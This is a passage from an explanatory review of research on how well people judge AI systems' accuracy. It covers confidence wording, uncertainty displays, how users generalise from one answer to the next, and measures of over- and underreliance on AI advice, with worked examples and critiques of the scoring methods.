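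The calibration gap is harder to interpret, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included many more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant with a realistic idea of the model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. This overestimate does not explain the discrimination gap, because raising every estimate by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged.

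For trivia, the calibration gap was also small, at 0.165 against 0.141, but the errors differed. The model's probabilities were somewhat too low, while users' estimates were often too high. Steyvers and colleagues show this with another score called overconfidence error, which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It was 0.008 for the model and 0.084 for users.

Each participant judged too few answers for a reliable individual ECE, so the researchers pooled everyone's estimates, which can hide errors. If one person gives 80% to answers that are always right and another gives 80% to answers that are right 60% of the time, their combined ECE is 0. The AUC figures do not have this problem because the researchers calculated an AUC for each participant and then averaged them.

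### The effect of wording and length

The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had altered. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Some were long, some were short, and some gave only that opening phrase and the answer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The ones with only the phrase and the answer had about nine words.

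As expected, participants gave the lowest estimates to "not sure" and the highest to "sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, and the data were 25 times more likely if explanation length had an effect than if it did not. The extra text did not help them spot mistakes. Average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the analysis favoured no real difference. Both figures are low because the researchers deliberately made the wording uninformative.

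Steyvers and colleagues suggest but did not test two reasons why models write more confidently than their own probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after choosing its answer, so the most probable continuation may be text that supports that answer, even if the answer was doubtful.

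### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to wording, a chatbot could word its answers to convey the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit with a simple rule. For GPT-3.5, the rule uses "not sure" when the model's confidence is 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it is between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it is higher.

The researchers simulated a chatbot that followed this rule, rather than testing one with participants. From the estimates they had already collected, they kept only those for which the participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. Users' AUC rose to 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM 2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o mini, and ECE fell to 0.150, 0.225 and 0.111 respectively. On the trivia questions, users were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. A smaller experiment with 81 people, in which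 the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results for the multiple-choice questions.

The simulation probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.649 and ECE was 0.203. This is a little over half of the improvement from the best thresholds, though the average includes thresholds nobody would choose. On the other hand, a real user might learn that "I am not sure" was a reliable warning and respond to it more strongly. The participants had no chance to learn this, since the wording they saw was unrelated to the model's confidence.

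Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer and then chose their own, agreeing with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Selecting the trials with matched wording did not improve participants' accuracy, because knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who has no better one. That knowledge would help the user in the hundred-task example, who gets 70% of unusual tasks right alone. The usefulness of better discrimination therefore depends on the user's alternatives, which a measure of decision loss takes into account but ECE and AUC do not.

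Steyvers and colleagues tested three models that much more capable ones have since replaced, so the sizes of the gaps may well have changed. If models became more accurate and users judged them as before, users would overestimate them less. The discrimination gap could widen, however, if the mistakes that better models still make are harder to notice.

### How well models can identify their own mistakes

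When a model's wording matches its confidence, users get only the information that confidence contains. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that it contains less than good calibration scores suggest. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated if that confidence equals its overall accuracy, but the confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

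Yona and colleagues collected published AUC figures for models' confidence in factual answers and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions, has well-calibrated confidence and has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence was low, this model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. Several of the published figures come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the range could be out of date, but the relationship between AUC and lost answers does not depend on the model.

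Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that models keep answering but word each answer to reflect their internal uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a different one. This is close to the rule that Steyvers and colleagues simulated. Such wording accurately tells users how consistent the model is, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for individual passages of an answer, notes that measures based on consistency give the lowest uncertainty in these cases. Yona and colleagues accept this limit, calling such errors "honest mistakes" and saying that only more knowledge can correct them.

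The calibration gap between a model and its users also depends partly on which measure of the model's confidence the researcher uses. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared three confidence signals for the same 554 moves by GPT-4.1 in a puzzle that it solved with a partner. The raw token probabilities were overconfident. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The constant here was 16.5, which would turn a probability of 99.9% into about 60% if there were only two options. Asking the model separately for its belief gave the best combination of calibration and discrimination. In this puzzle, a gap measured against the raw probabilities might have been quite different from one measured against another signal.

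### Showing uncertainty on the screen

Developers can also display a model's confidence next to its answer. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty and argues that current practice is poorly suited to helping people make real decisions. Recent experiments with such displays give this view some support.

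Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how detailed a display of a model's uncertainty should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a bar with one figure for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, or the text with uncertain words shaded in red. Participants could follow links and search the web before deciding.

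| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | no significant change | no significant change |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) as when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gain and the loss in accuracy almost cancel. This suggests that the shading made people trust the AI more in general without helping them identify its mistakes.

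The diagram of reasoning steps, by contrast, reduced people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, yet they checked less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, the diagram did not improve their judgement, and fewer of them looked at evidence that could have corrected the AI.

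The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in their visual form and their source of uncertainty estimates. The word shading used token probabilities, while the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty for the bar and the diagram. A token probability may be low just because two synonyms would fit equally well, so red shading does not necessarily mark a doubtful fact. The researchers also deliberately kept realistic uncertainty estimates, which are often overconfident when the answer is wrong, so a display could show high confidence in a wrong answer.

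Another risk of highlighting, according to *SpanUQ*, is that people who see some doubtful passages marked may assume that somebody has checked the rest. One way to avoid this is to mark everything. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase according to a factuality score, and they found it easier to check than plain text. But people can prefer a design and trust it more without their trust becoming more accurate.

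A stronger test compares trust in systems that deserve different amounts of it. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 100 people used a visual display of uncertainty to judge two models, one designed to be more uncertain than the other. Participants rated the more uncertain model as less trustworthy, giving it an average of 3.51 against 2.91 for the other, on a scale where lower numbers meant more trust. The paper treats this as evidence of trust calibration, but it is better evidence of discrimination, the ability to tell more trustworthy systems from less trustworthy ones, because the ratings were in the right order but there was no reference value to show whether either was too high or too low.

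Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied displays on a much larger scale. They showed 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly one example of a conversation with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of the following:

- no indicator
- a label saying that confidence was high or low
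- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

The indicators slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This is reasonable, since knowing whether an answer is right is better evidence than an indicator. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicator. Because each person judged only one answer, the experiment could not measure how well individuals told right answers from wrong ones.

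Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users point to a more basic problem, which is that people disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but the differences matter for calibration. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and is given a confidence of 85%. Someone who reads this as a proportion expects three false claims in every such answer, while someone who reads it as a probability expects most such answers to have none. ECE tests only whether the figure is right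 as a probability, so a model could score perfectly and still mislead anyone who reads the figure as a proportion.

People may also not look for confidence figures. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that asking the AI about its confidence was one of the least common ways to check an answer, while looking for more information online was one of the most common.

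### Telling lay users about a model's limits

Developers can instead warn people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested such warnings with 418 people broadly representative of the UK population. They judged an AI system that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Each person saw 15 cases, with scores for how likely melanoma was and how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. They rated each prediction from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

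Beforehand, the researchers had given each participant one of five introductions. One had no examples, while others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fullest added a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance, using six different figures for performance. Compared with the introduction that had no examples, the warning significantly changed the calibration of trust ratings in three of the six analyses and of accuracy estimates in four. The introductions together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in each, while the set of 15 cases a person saw accounted for 31% of the variation for trust ratings and 33% for accuracy estimates. The researchers conclude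 that experience with the system matters more than what people hear about it beforehand.

The share of variation in calibration explained by the set of cases partly reflects how the researchers calculated calibration. Suppose everyone rates every prediction at 70. People who see a set in which the AI is right 70% of the time will have no error, and people who see a set in which it is right 50% of the time will have an error of 20 points. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though it had no effect on anyone's ratings. The ratings themselves are a better guide to what people noticed, and the sets explained only about 6% of the variation in trust and 7% in accuracy estimates. People apparently noticed some differences between the sets, but far fewer than the calibration figures suggest.

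Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants had little opportunity to learn because the researchers did not tell them which predictions were correct. Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so asking lay users about each separately may produce three versions of the same answer.

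## How people generalise from one AI answer to the next

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge answers they could already see. A user deciding whether to hand over a new task has no answer yet and must infer how the system will do from how it did on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They call the way people make them the human generalisation function, written b(x | x′, f). It gives a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing the model's answer to a different question, x′.

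### How a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. In practice people choose what to ask, and their choices depend on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define human-deployed performance as the share of right answers among the questions people choose to give the model:

human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

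Here t is 1 if the model's answer to question x is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h is the share of people's questions to that model that are question x.

Their example compares two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The calculus model is at least as good on every question, but a user may wrongly conclude that it can do all mathematics, while correctly concluding that the arithmetic model can only do arithmetic. If the user asks each model only the kinds of question they think it can answer, in equal numbers, the arithmetic model's human-deployed performance is 100% and the calculus model's is 67%.

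With 100 questions of each kind, the calculus model still gives 200 right answers, along with 100 wrong ones, while the arithmetic model gives 100 right answers. The user is worse off with the calculus model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Human-deployed performance does not measure how many right answers a model gives, because it is an average over whatever people ask, so a model that people use once, successfully, gets a perfect score.

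Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one does at least as well as the other on every question. The better model only has to get at least one question wrong, and the weaker model has to get at least one right. In the proof, people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the better model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. Nobody would use the models that way, so the proof does not show that reversals are common.

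A more realistic reversal could happen in the hundred-task example. The user gives the assistant every task, so its human-deployed performance is 84%. Suppose a worse version gets only four of the 20 unusual tasks right instead of eight, but fails so obviously that the user takes those tasks back. Human-deployed performance rises to 95%, because the assistant gets 76 of its remaining 80 tasks right. The user is better off too, with 90 right answers instead of 84, 14 of them their own. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model that is very good on average can still be difficult to use productively when its reliability is uneven and users cannot see where it is weak.

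### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of human generalisation in an online survey. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered another question, and revised their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks designed to be difficult for language models. The survey did not name any model, so the participants' estimates reflect what they thought of language models in general.

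Most random pairs of questions had no effect on people's beliefs, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and showed more of those pairs to later participants.

BERT could learn to predict these changes. Given the two questions and whether the AI had answered one of them correctly, it separated pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not with an AUC of 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. A rule that used only whether the answer was correct scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, so the content of the questions mattered.

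However, random pairs would have made the test harder. Two thirds of its 492 pairs came from the 1% that the sampling method rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it rated least likely. GPT-4 scored only 0.64 on the same test, but it had ten examples to learn from, while BERT had more than 18,000.

People changed their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Vafa and colleagues found this pattern in both the survey data and BERT's predictions. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These figures show only whether a belief was likely to change, not by how much.

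### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People may generalise this way because they judge an AI as they would a person. BERT predicted that a model's right answer to a basic question about colour would rarely affect people's beliefs about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would do so more often. This would be sensible if the model were a person, since anyone who can't name a colour will probably struggle with chemistry. People make similar inferences about robots. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people who saw a robot succeed at a difficult task trusted it with simpler ones, but success at a simple task did not have the same effect on trust in difficult ones.

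Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term human projection for people's tendency to expect AI to find the same questions easy or hard as humans do. They tested it with 414 school mathematics questions. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It did no worse on the questions that people found hard, although participants expected it to. For each extra 10 points in the share of people who failed a question, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by 3.2 points, compared with 6.5 points when they made predictions about another person. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a question that people found easy than when it failed a hard one.

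Projection can lead people who see an AI outperform humans on hard questions to conclude, wrongly, that it must also outperform them on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux created a set of easy questions on which people did better than the AI (78% against 66%) and a set of hard ones on which the AI did better (66% against 23%). Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants still ended up choosing it for both sets. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15% did.

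A later experiment did not find the expected larger drop in reliance after errors on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants saw all ten results and a summary, so they had less need to guess from a single failure, and projection may matter most when people have seen very little of a system.

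The bids also suggest poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense. A risk-neutral person would bid 50 cents multiplied by the expected chance of success, so the average bids correspond to expectations of about 54%, 48% and 42%, after participants had seen success rates of 90%, 70% and 50% respectively. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about doing this well could explain some of the shortfall. Those doubts would only partly explain why expectations differed by only 12 points when the success rates differed by 40.

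People also carry expectations between tasks that have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carry-over irrational because the tasks are unrelated. This seems too strict, because participants knew they were using the same assistant, and a good record on one task is some evidence of general competence.

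*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. People also learned slowly within tasks. Biswas and colleagues asked participants how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate, and used the replies to calculate how far each person's beliefs should move under Bayes' rule, but participants' actual beliefs moved only about half that far.

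These habits would do little harm if the same tasks were difficult for AI systems and people. In a small test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that participants' predictions were better calibrated for other people than for language models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used models' internal activity, recorded before they began an answer, to predict whether they would succeed at mathematics and coding problems. The activity reflected a model-specific form of difficulty that differed systematically from human judgements. Human difficulty is therefore probably the wrong guide to whether a model will succeed, and the model's internal activity is a better one.

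### Comparing models at different stakes

Vafa and colleagues next asked which models suit the way people generalise. They used BERT to estimate what someone would believe after seeing one of a model's answers, then compared this belief with how the model did on another question. Their score for each pair is called weighted accuracy:

ℓ = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers the other question correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the estimated belief that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. High belief earns points when the model is right, and low belief when it is wrong. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1.

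Each α corresponds to a threshold, α / (1 + α), for using the model. With α at 1, a person should use it if they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. With α at 99, a mistake matters 99 times as much as a success, and the threshold is 99%. Five of the eight models scored as follows:

| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.466 |
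| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them, because people become overconfident.

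The evidence for this is thin. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. Each score is based on 500 sampled pairs, and the paper gives no margins of error. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates from judgements about unnamed systems, so nobody in the study had formed an opinion of GPT-4 by using it.

The scores at 99% also don't show what people would hand over to the model. Wrong answers make up almost the whole score at that threshold, so a score of 0.38 means the average belief in answers that turned out wrong was about 62%. Someone whose belief is 62% would not use the model if their threshold were 99%. The score still penalises the model for that belief, even though the belief would have caused no harm.

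A more accurate model may also score lower at 99% because people see it succeed more often. Suppose people's belief averages 65% after a right answer and 55% after a wrong one, whatever the next question is. A model that is right 80% of the time would produce an average belief of 63%, and one that is right 40% of the time, 59%. If only wrong answers counted, the better model would score 0.37 and the weaker one 0.41. People have sensibly raised their opinion of the better model, and its mistakes need not be any more surprising.

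### A score that rewards false certainty

Weighted accuracy has a more basic fault, which is that a person can often improve their score by claiming to be certain. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score before scaling is:

pb + α(1 − p)(1 − b) = α(1 − p) + b[p − α(1 − p)]

This is a straight line in b, so the best score is always at one end. When p is above the threshold, the best belief is 1, and when p is below it, the best belief is 0. For an assistant that is right 84% of the time, the scaled scores are:

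| Belief | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 0.84 (the true rate) | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

When b is a probability, weighted accuracy never gives the best score to the true probability. On the hundred tasks, with α at 1, a user who knows that the assistant is right on 95% of routine tasks and 40% of unusual ones scores 0.83, while a user who is certain that it is always right scores 0.84. Weighted accuracy makes sense for scoring decisions, with b set to 1 for using the model and 0 for not using it, but not for scoring probabilities.

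Vafa and colleagues repeated the comparison with cross-entropy, another name for log loss, and found a similar pattern. GPT-4 was best at the 50% and 95% thresholds and worst at 99%. In its ordinary form, cross-entropy gives the best expected score to the true probability. Extra weight on wrong answers removes this property. The best belief under the usual weighted version is:

p / [p + α(1 − p)]

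For an assistant that is right 84% of the time, the score favours a belief of 84% when α is 1 but only 5% when α is 99. The check therefore supports GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold but cannot support the result at 99%, where the score would still favour a belief far below the assistant's actual accuracy.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the study using models from 2025 or 2026. Much more capable models have since replaced the eight it tested, so its rankings are mainly of historical interest. The way people generalise may also have changed, and Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting new examples over time.

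### Expecting success and wanting a particular answer

All these studies treat an answer as either right or wrong. Many requests, such as one for a cover letter, have no single right answer, and a competent reply can still disappoint. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, studied what people want such replies to contain. These expectations are requirements, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured predictions, in the terms used earlier for the formula from Bisconti and colleagues.

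Li and colleagues started from 4.8 million real interactions with chatbots. They reasoned that users reveal what they wanted when they ask for changes, so they had a language model extract expectations from users' follow-up messages. The resulting benchmark, ExpectBench, contains 12,000 conversations and 34,876 expectations, an average of 2.91 per conversation. Of six models given the users' original requests, GPT-4o met the expectations best, averaging 2.72 out of 5.

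The researchers also asked the models to predict what each user would want, and measured coverage, the share of the user's expectations that matched at least one prediction. Even with ten guesses per request, the best model covered only about 40%, or a little over one expectation in a typical conversation. Vafa and colleagues had instead measured how well people predict models.

Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. In one conversation, a user asked for a cover letter, then for a less grandiose and more fun version, then found that too excited and asked for a witty joke. The user may not have known what they wanted until they saw the drafts. ExpectBench also leaves out people who were satisfied with the first reply, so its scores probably understate how often chatbots give users what they want. Apart from GPT-4o, the researchers tested only small models with seven to nine billion parameters.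 GPT-4o also graded the replies, including its own, though its grades agreed closely with those of four human judges on a sample of 283 expectations.

ExpectBench excludes coding and mathematics because they usually have clear standards of correctness. For the remaining tasks, such as writing letters, a forecast of 84% success could mean that 84% of the letters will be free of errors, or that the user will be happy to send 84% of them. A researcher has to decide which counts as success before comparing the forecast with the assistant's performance.

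## Measuring trust by the cost of relying wrongly

Researchers can also study what people do with an AI system's advice, rather than what they expect of the system. Some measures count how often people follow the advice, while others calculate the losses from their mistakes.

Most of these measures need two answers from each person, one before seeing the advice and one after. Suppose the user in the hundred-task example works this way, and every task is a yes-or-no question. If the user and the assistant make their mistakes more or less independently, the tasks divide roughly as follows:

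| Who is right at first | Routine | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 53 | 6 | 59 |
| Only the assistant | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Only the user | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Neither | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The person and the AI disagree on the 36 tasks that only one of them gets right, so following the AI's advice can help or harm only on those tasks.

### Counting what people do with advice

The agreement fraction is the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It is 100% for the user in the example, who always follows the assistant. But a user who ignored the assistant would still score 64%, because the two give the same answer on 64 tasks. The switch fraction, the share of answers that a person changes after seeing the advice, excludes these coincidental matches. It is 36% for the first user and zero for the second. Neither measure shows whether following the advice was a good idea.

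Measures of overreliance and underreliance take into account whether the advice was correct. Overreliance is usually defined as the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of right advice that a person rejects. A user who always follows the advice therefore scores 100% on overreliance and 0% on underreliance.

This user's best strategy is to follow the assistant on routine tasks and work alone on unusual ones, which gives 76 + 14 = 90 right answers. Yet this strategy scores 50% for overreliance, because the final answer still matches the assistant's on eight of its 16 mistakes. On five of those eight, the user would have made the same mistake alone. The other three are routine tasks, on which the user cannot tell the assistant's rare errors from its successes. A high overreliance score therefore does not prove that a person could have decided better.

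### Ratios for accepting and rejecting advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agree at first, since nobody can tell from such a case whom the person relied on. Their approach comes from research on human advisers, in which a "judge" makes a decision, hears advice and then decides again. Four outcomes remain:

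| First answer | Advice | Person follows the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives one ratio. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in the first row in which the person follows the advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in the second row in which the person keeps the first answer:

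RAIR = correct AI reliance / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = correct self-reliance / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

On the hundred tasks, the user who always follows the assistant has a RAIR of 25/25 = 1 and an RSR of 0/11 = 0. The best strategy has a RAIR of 23/25 = 0.92 and an RSR of 8/11 = 0.73. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score on both is mostly a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

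The two ratios are most informative together. If someone can't tell when the AI is right and switches to its answer at a fixed rate, their ratios add up to 1 on average, whatever the rate. A sum above 1 indicates some ability to tell good advice from bad. The sum is 1.65 for the best strategy.

This sum changes how to interpret the experiment in the same paper. Participants decided whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their minds. One group also saw which words had influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

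| Group | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Explanations | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice quite well, but participants without explanations were mostly just sticking to their first answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their answer 72% of the time when it was right and 70% when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 69% and 61%, so the sum of the ratios rose from 1.01 to 1.08.

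The change in accuracy suggests that this small improvement was real. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points in the group with explanations and fell by 1.6 in the other, a statistically significant difference. Simply following the advice more often could not have helped, because the advice was right half the time. By the paper's standard, neither group relied appropriately, because that requires the person with advice to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

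Explanations do not always have this effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. People seem to have followed the AI more overall. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect. When most of the advice is correct, people can raise this score just by following the AI more often.

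### Pricing the mistakes

Counts and ratios treat all mistakes as equal. Rejecting advice that was 51% likely to be right, in favour of an answer that was 49% likely, counts the same as rejecting advice that was almost certain to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures mistakes by how much they lower the expected score. The score is set by a payoff, a rule that scores each decision according to how things turn out. For the hundred tasks, the payoff can be one point per right answer.

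They then calculate two standards. The rational baseline is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here those policies score 84 and 70, so the baseline is 84. The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the task, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. If the kind of task is the only useful clue, the benchmark is 90. The gap of 6 points, which Guo and colleagues call the value of rational complementation, is the most anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case.

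The user who always follows the assistant scores 84 and gains none of those 6 points, even though their expectations are perfectly calibrated on average.

To divide such a loss, Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they take the AI's answer. The best strategy has a level of 26/36, or 72%, because 26 of the 36 disagreements are on routine tasks. Next they work out the best score that anyone could get at the person's own reliance level, by following the AI on the cases where its advantage is greatest. With R for the benchmark, R₀ for the baseline, Rᵐ for this restricted score and B for the person's actual score, the two losses are:

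reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. The table gives both in points, before dividing by the gap of 6:

| User | Score | Reliance level | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
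| Follows on routine tasks only | 90 | 72% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 84 | 100% | 84 | 6 | 0 |
| Follows 72% of the time, at random | 80 | 72% | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Follows half the time, at random | 77 | 50% | 84 | 6 | 7 |
| Never follows | 70 | 0% | 70 | 20 | 0 |

The user in the third row illustrates a contradiction that Guo and colleagues see in the usual definitions. This user does better than a person working alone but worse than the assistant, which suggests underreliance. But about 13 of the user's 20 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests overreliance. Under the framework, the user relies on the assistant exactly as often as they should, but on the wrong tasks.

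For the user who always follows, all 6 points are reliance loss. This is correct by the definition, but it could mislead a designer. The user overrelies because they cannot tell the two kinds of task apart, but this doesn't appear as discrimination loss because they always follow. If the designer warns the user to rely on the assistant less, and the user then follows 72% of the time at random, the reliance loss disappears but the score drops from 84 to 80. Guo and colleagues accept that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other. The total is a sound measure of how much the user's decisions lower the score, but its two parts describe a pattern of choices, not the beliefs behind them.

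An error in a user's expectations lowers the score only if it changes a decision. The user who expects 75% on routine tasks and 20% on unusual ones is too pessimistic about both, but still hands over the right tasks and scores 90. The user who expects 86% and 82% hands over every task and loses 6 points.

Changing the payoffs can change which strategy is better. If each unusual task is worth five points, always following the assistant earns 76 + 40 = 116 points, while working alone earns 56 + 70 = 126. Always following is now worse than never following, and it falls 30 points short of the best strategy, which earns 146.

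### What the framework found in earlier experiments

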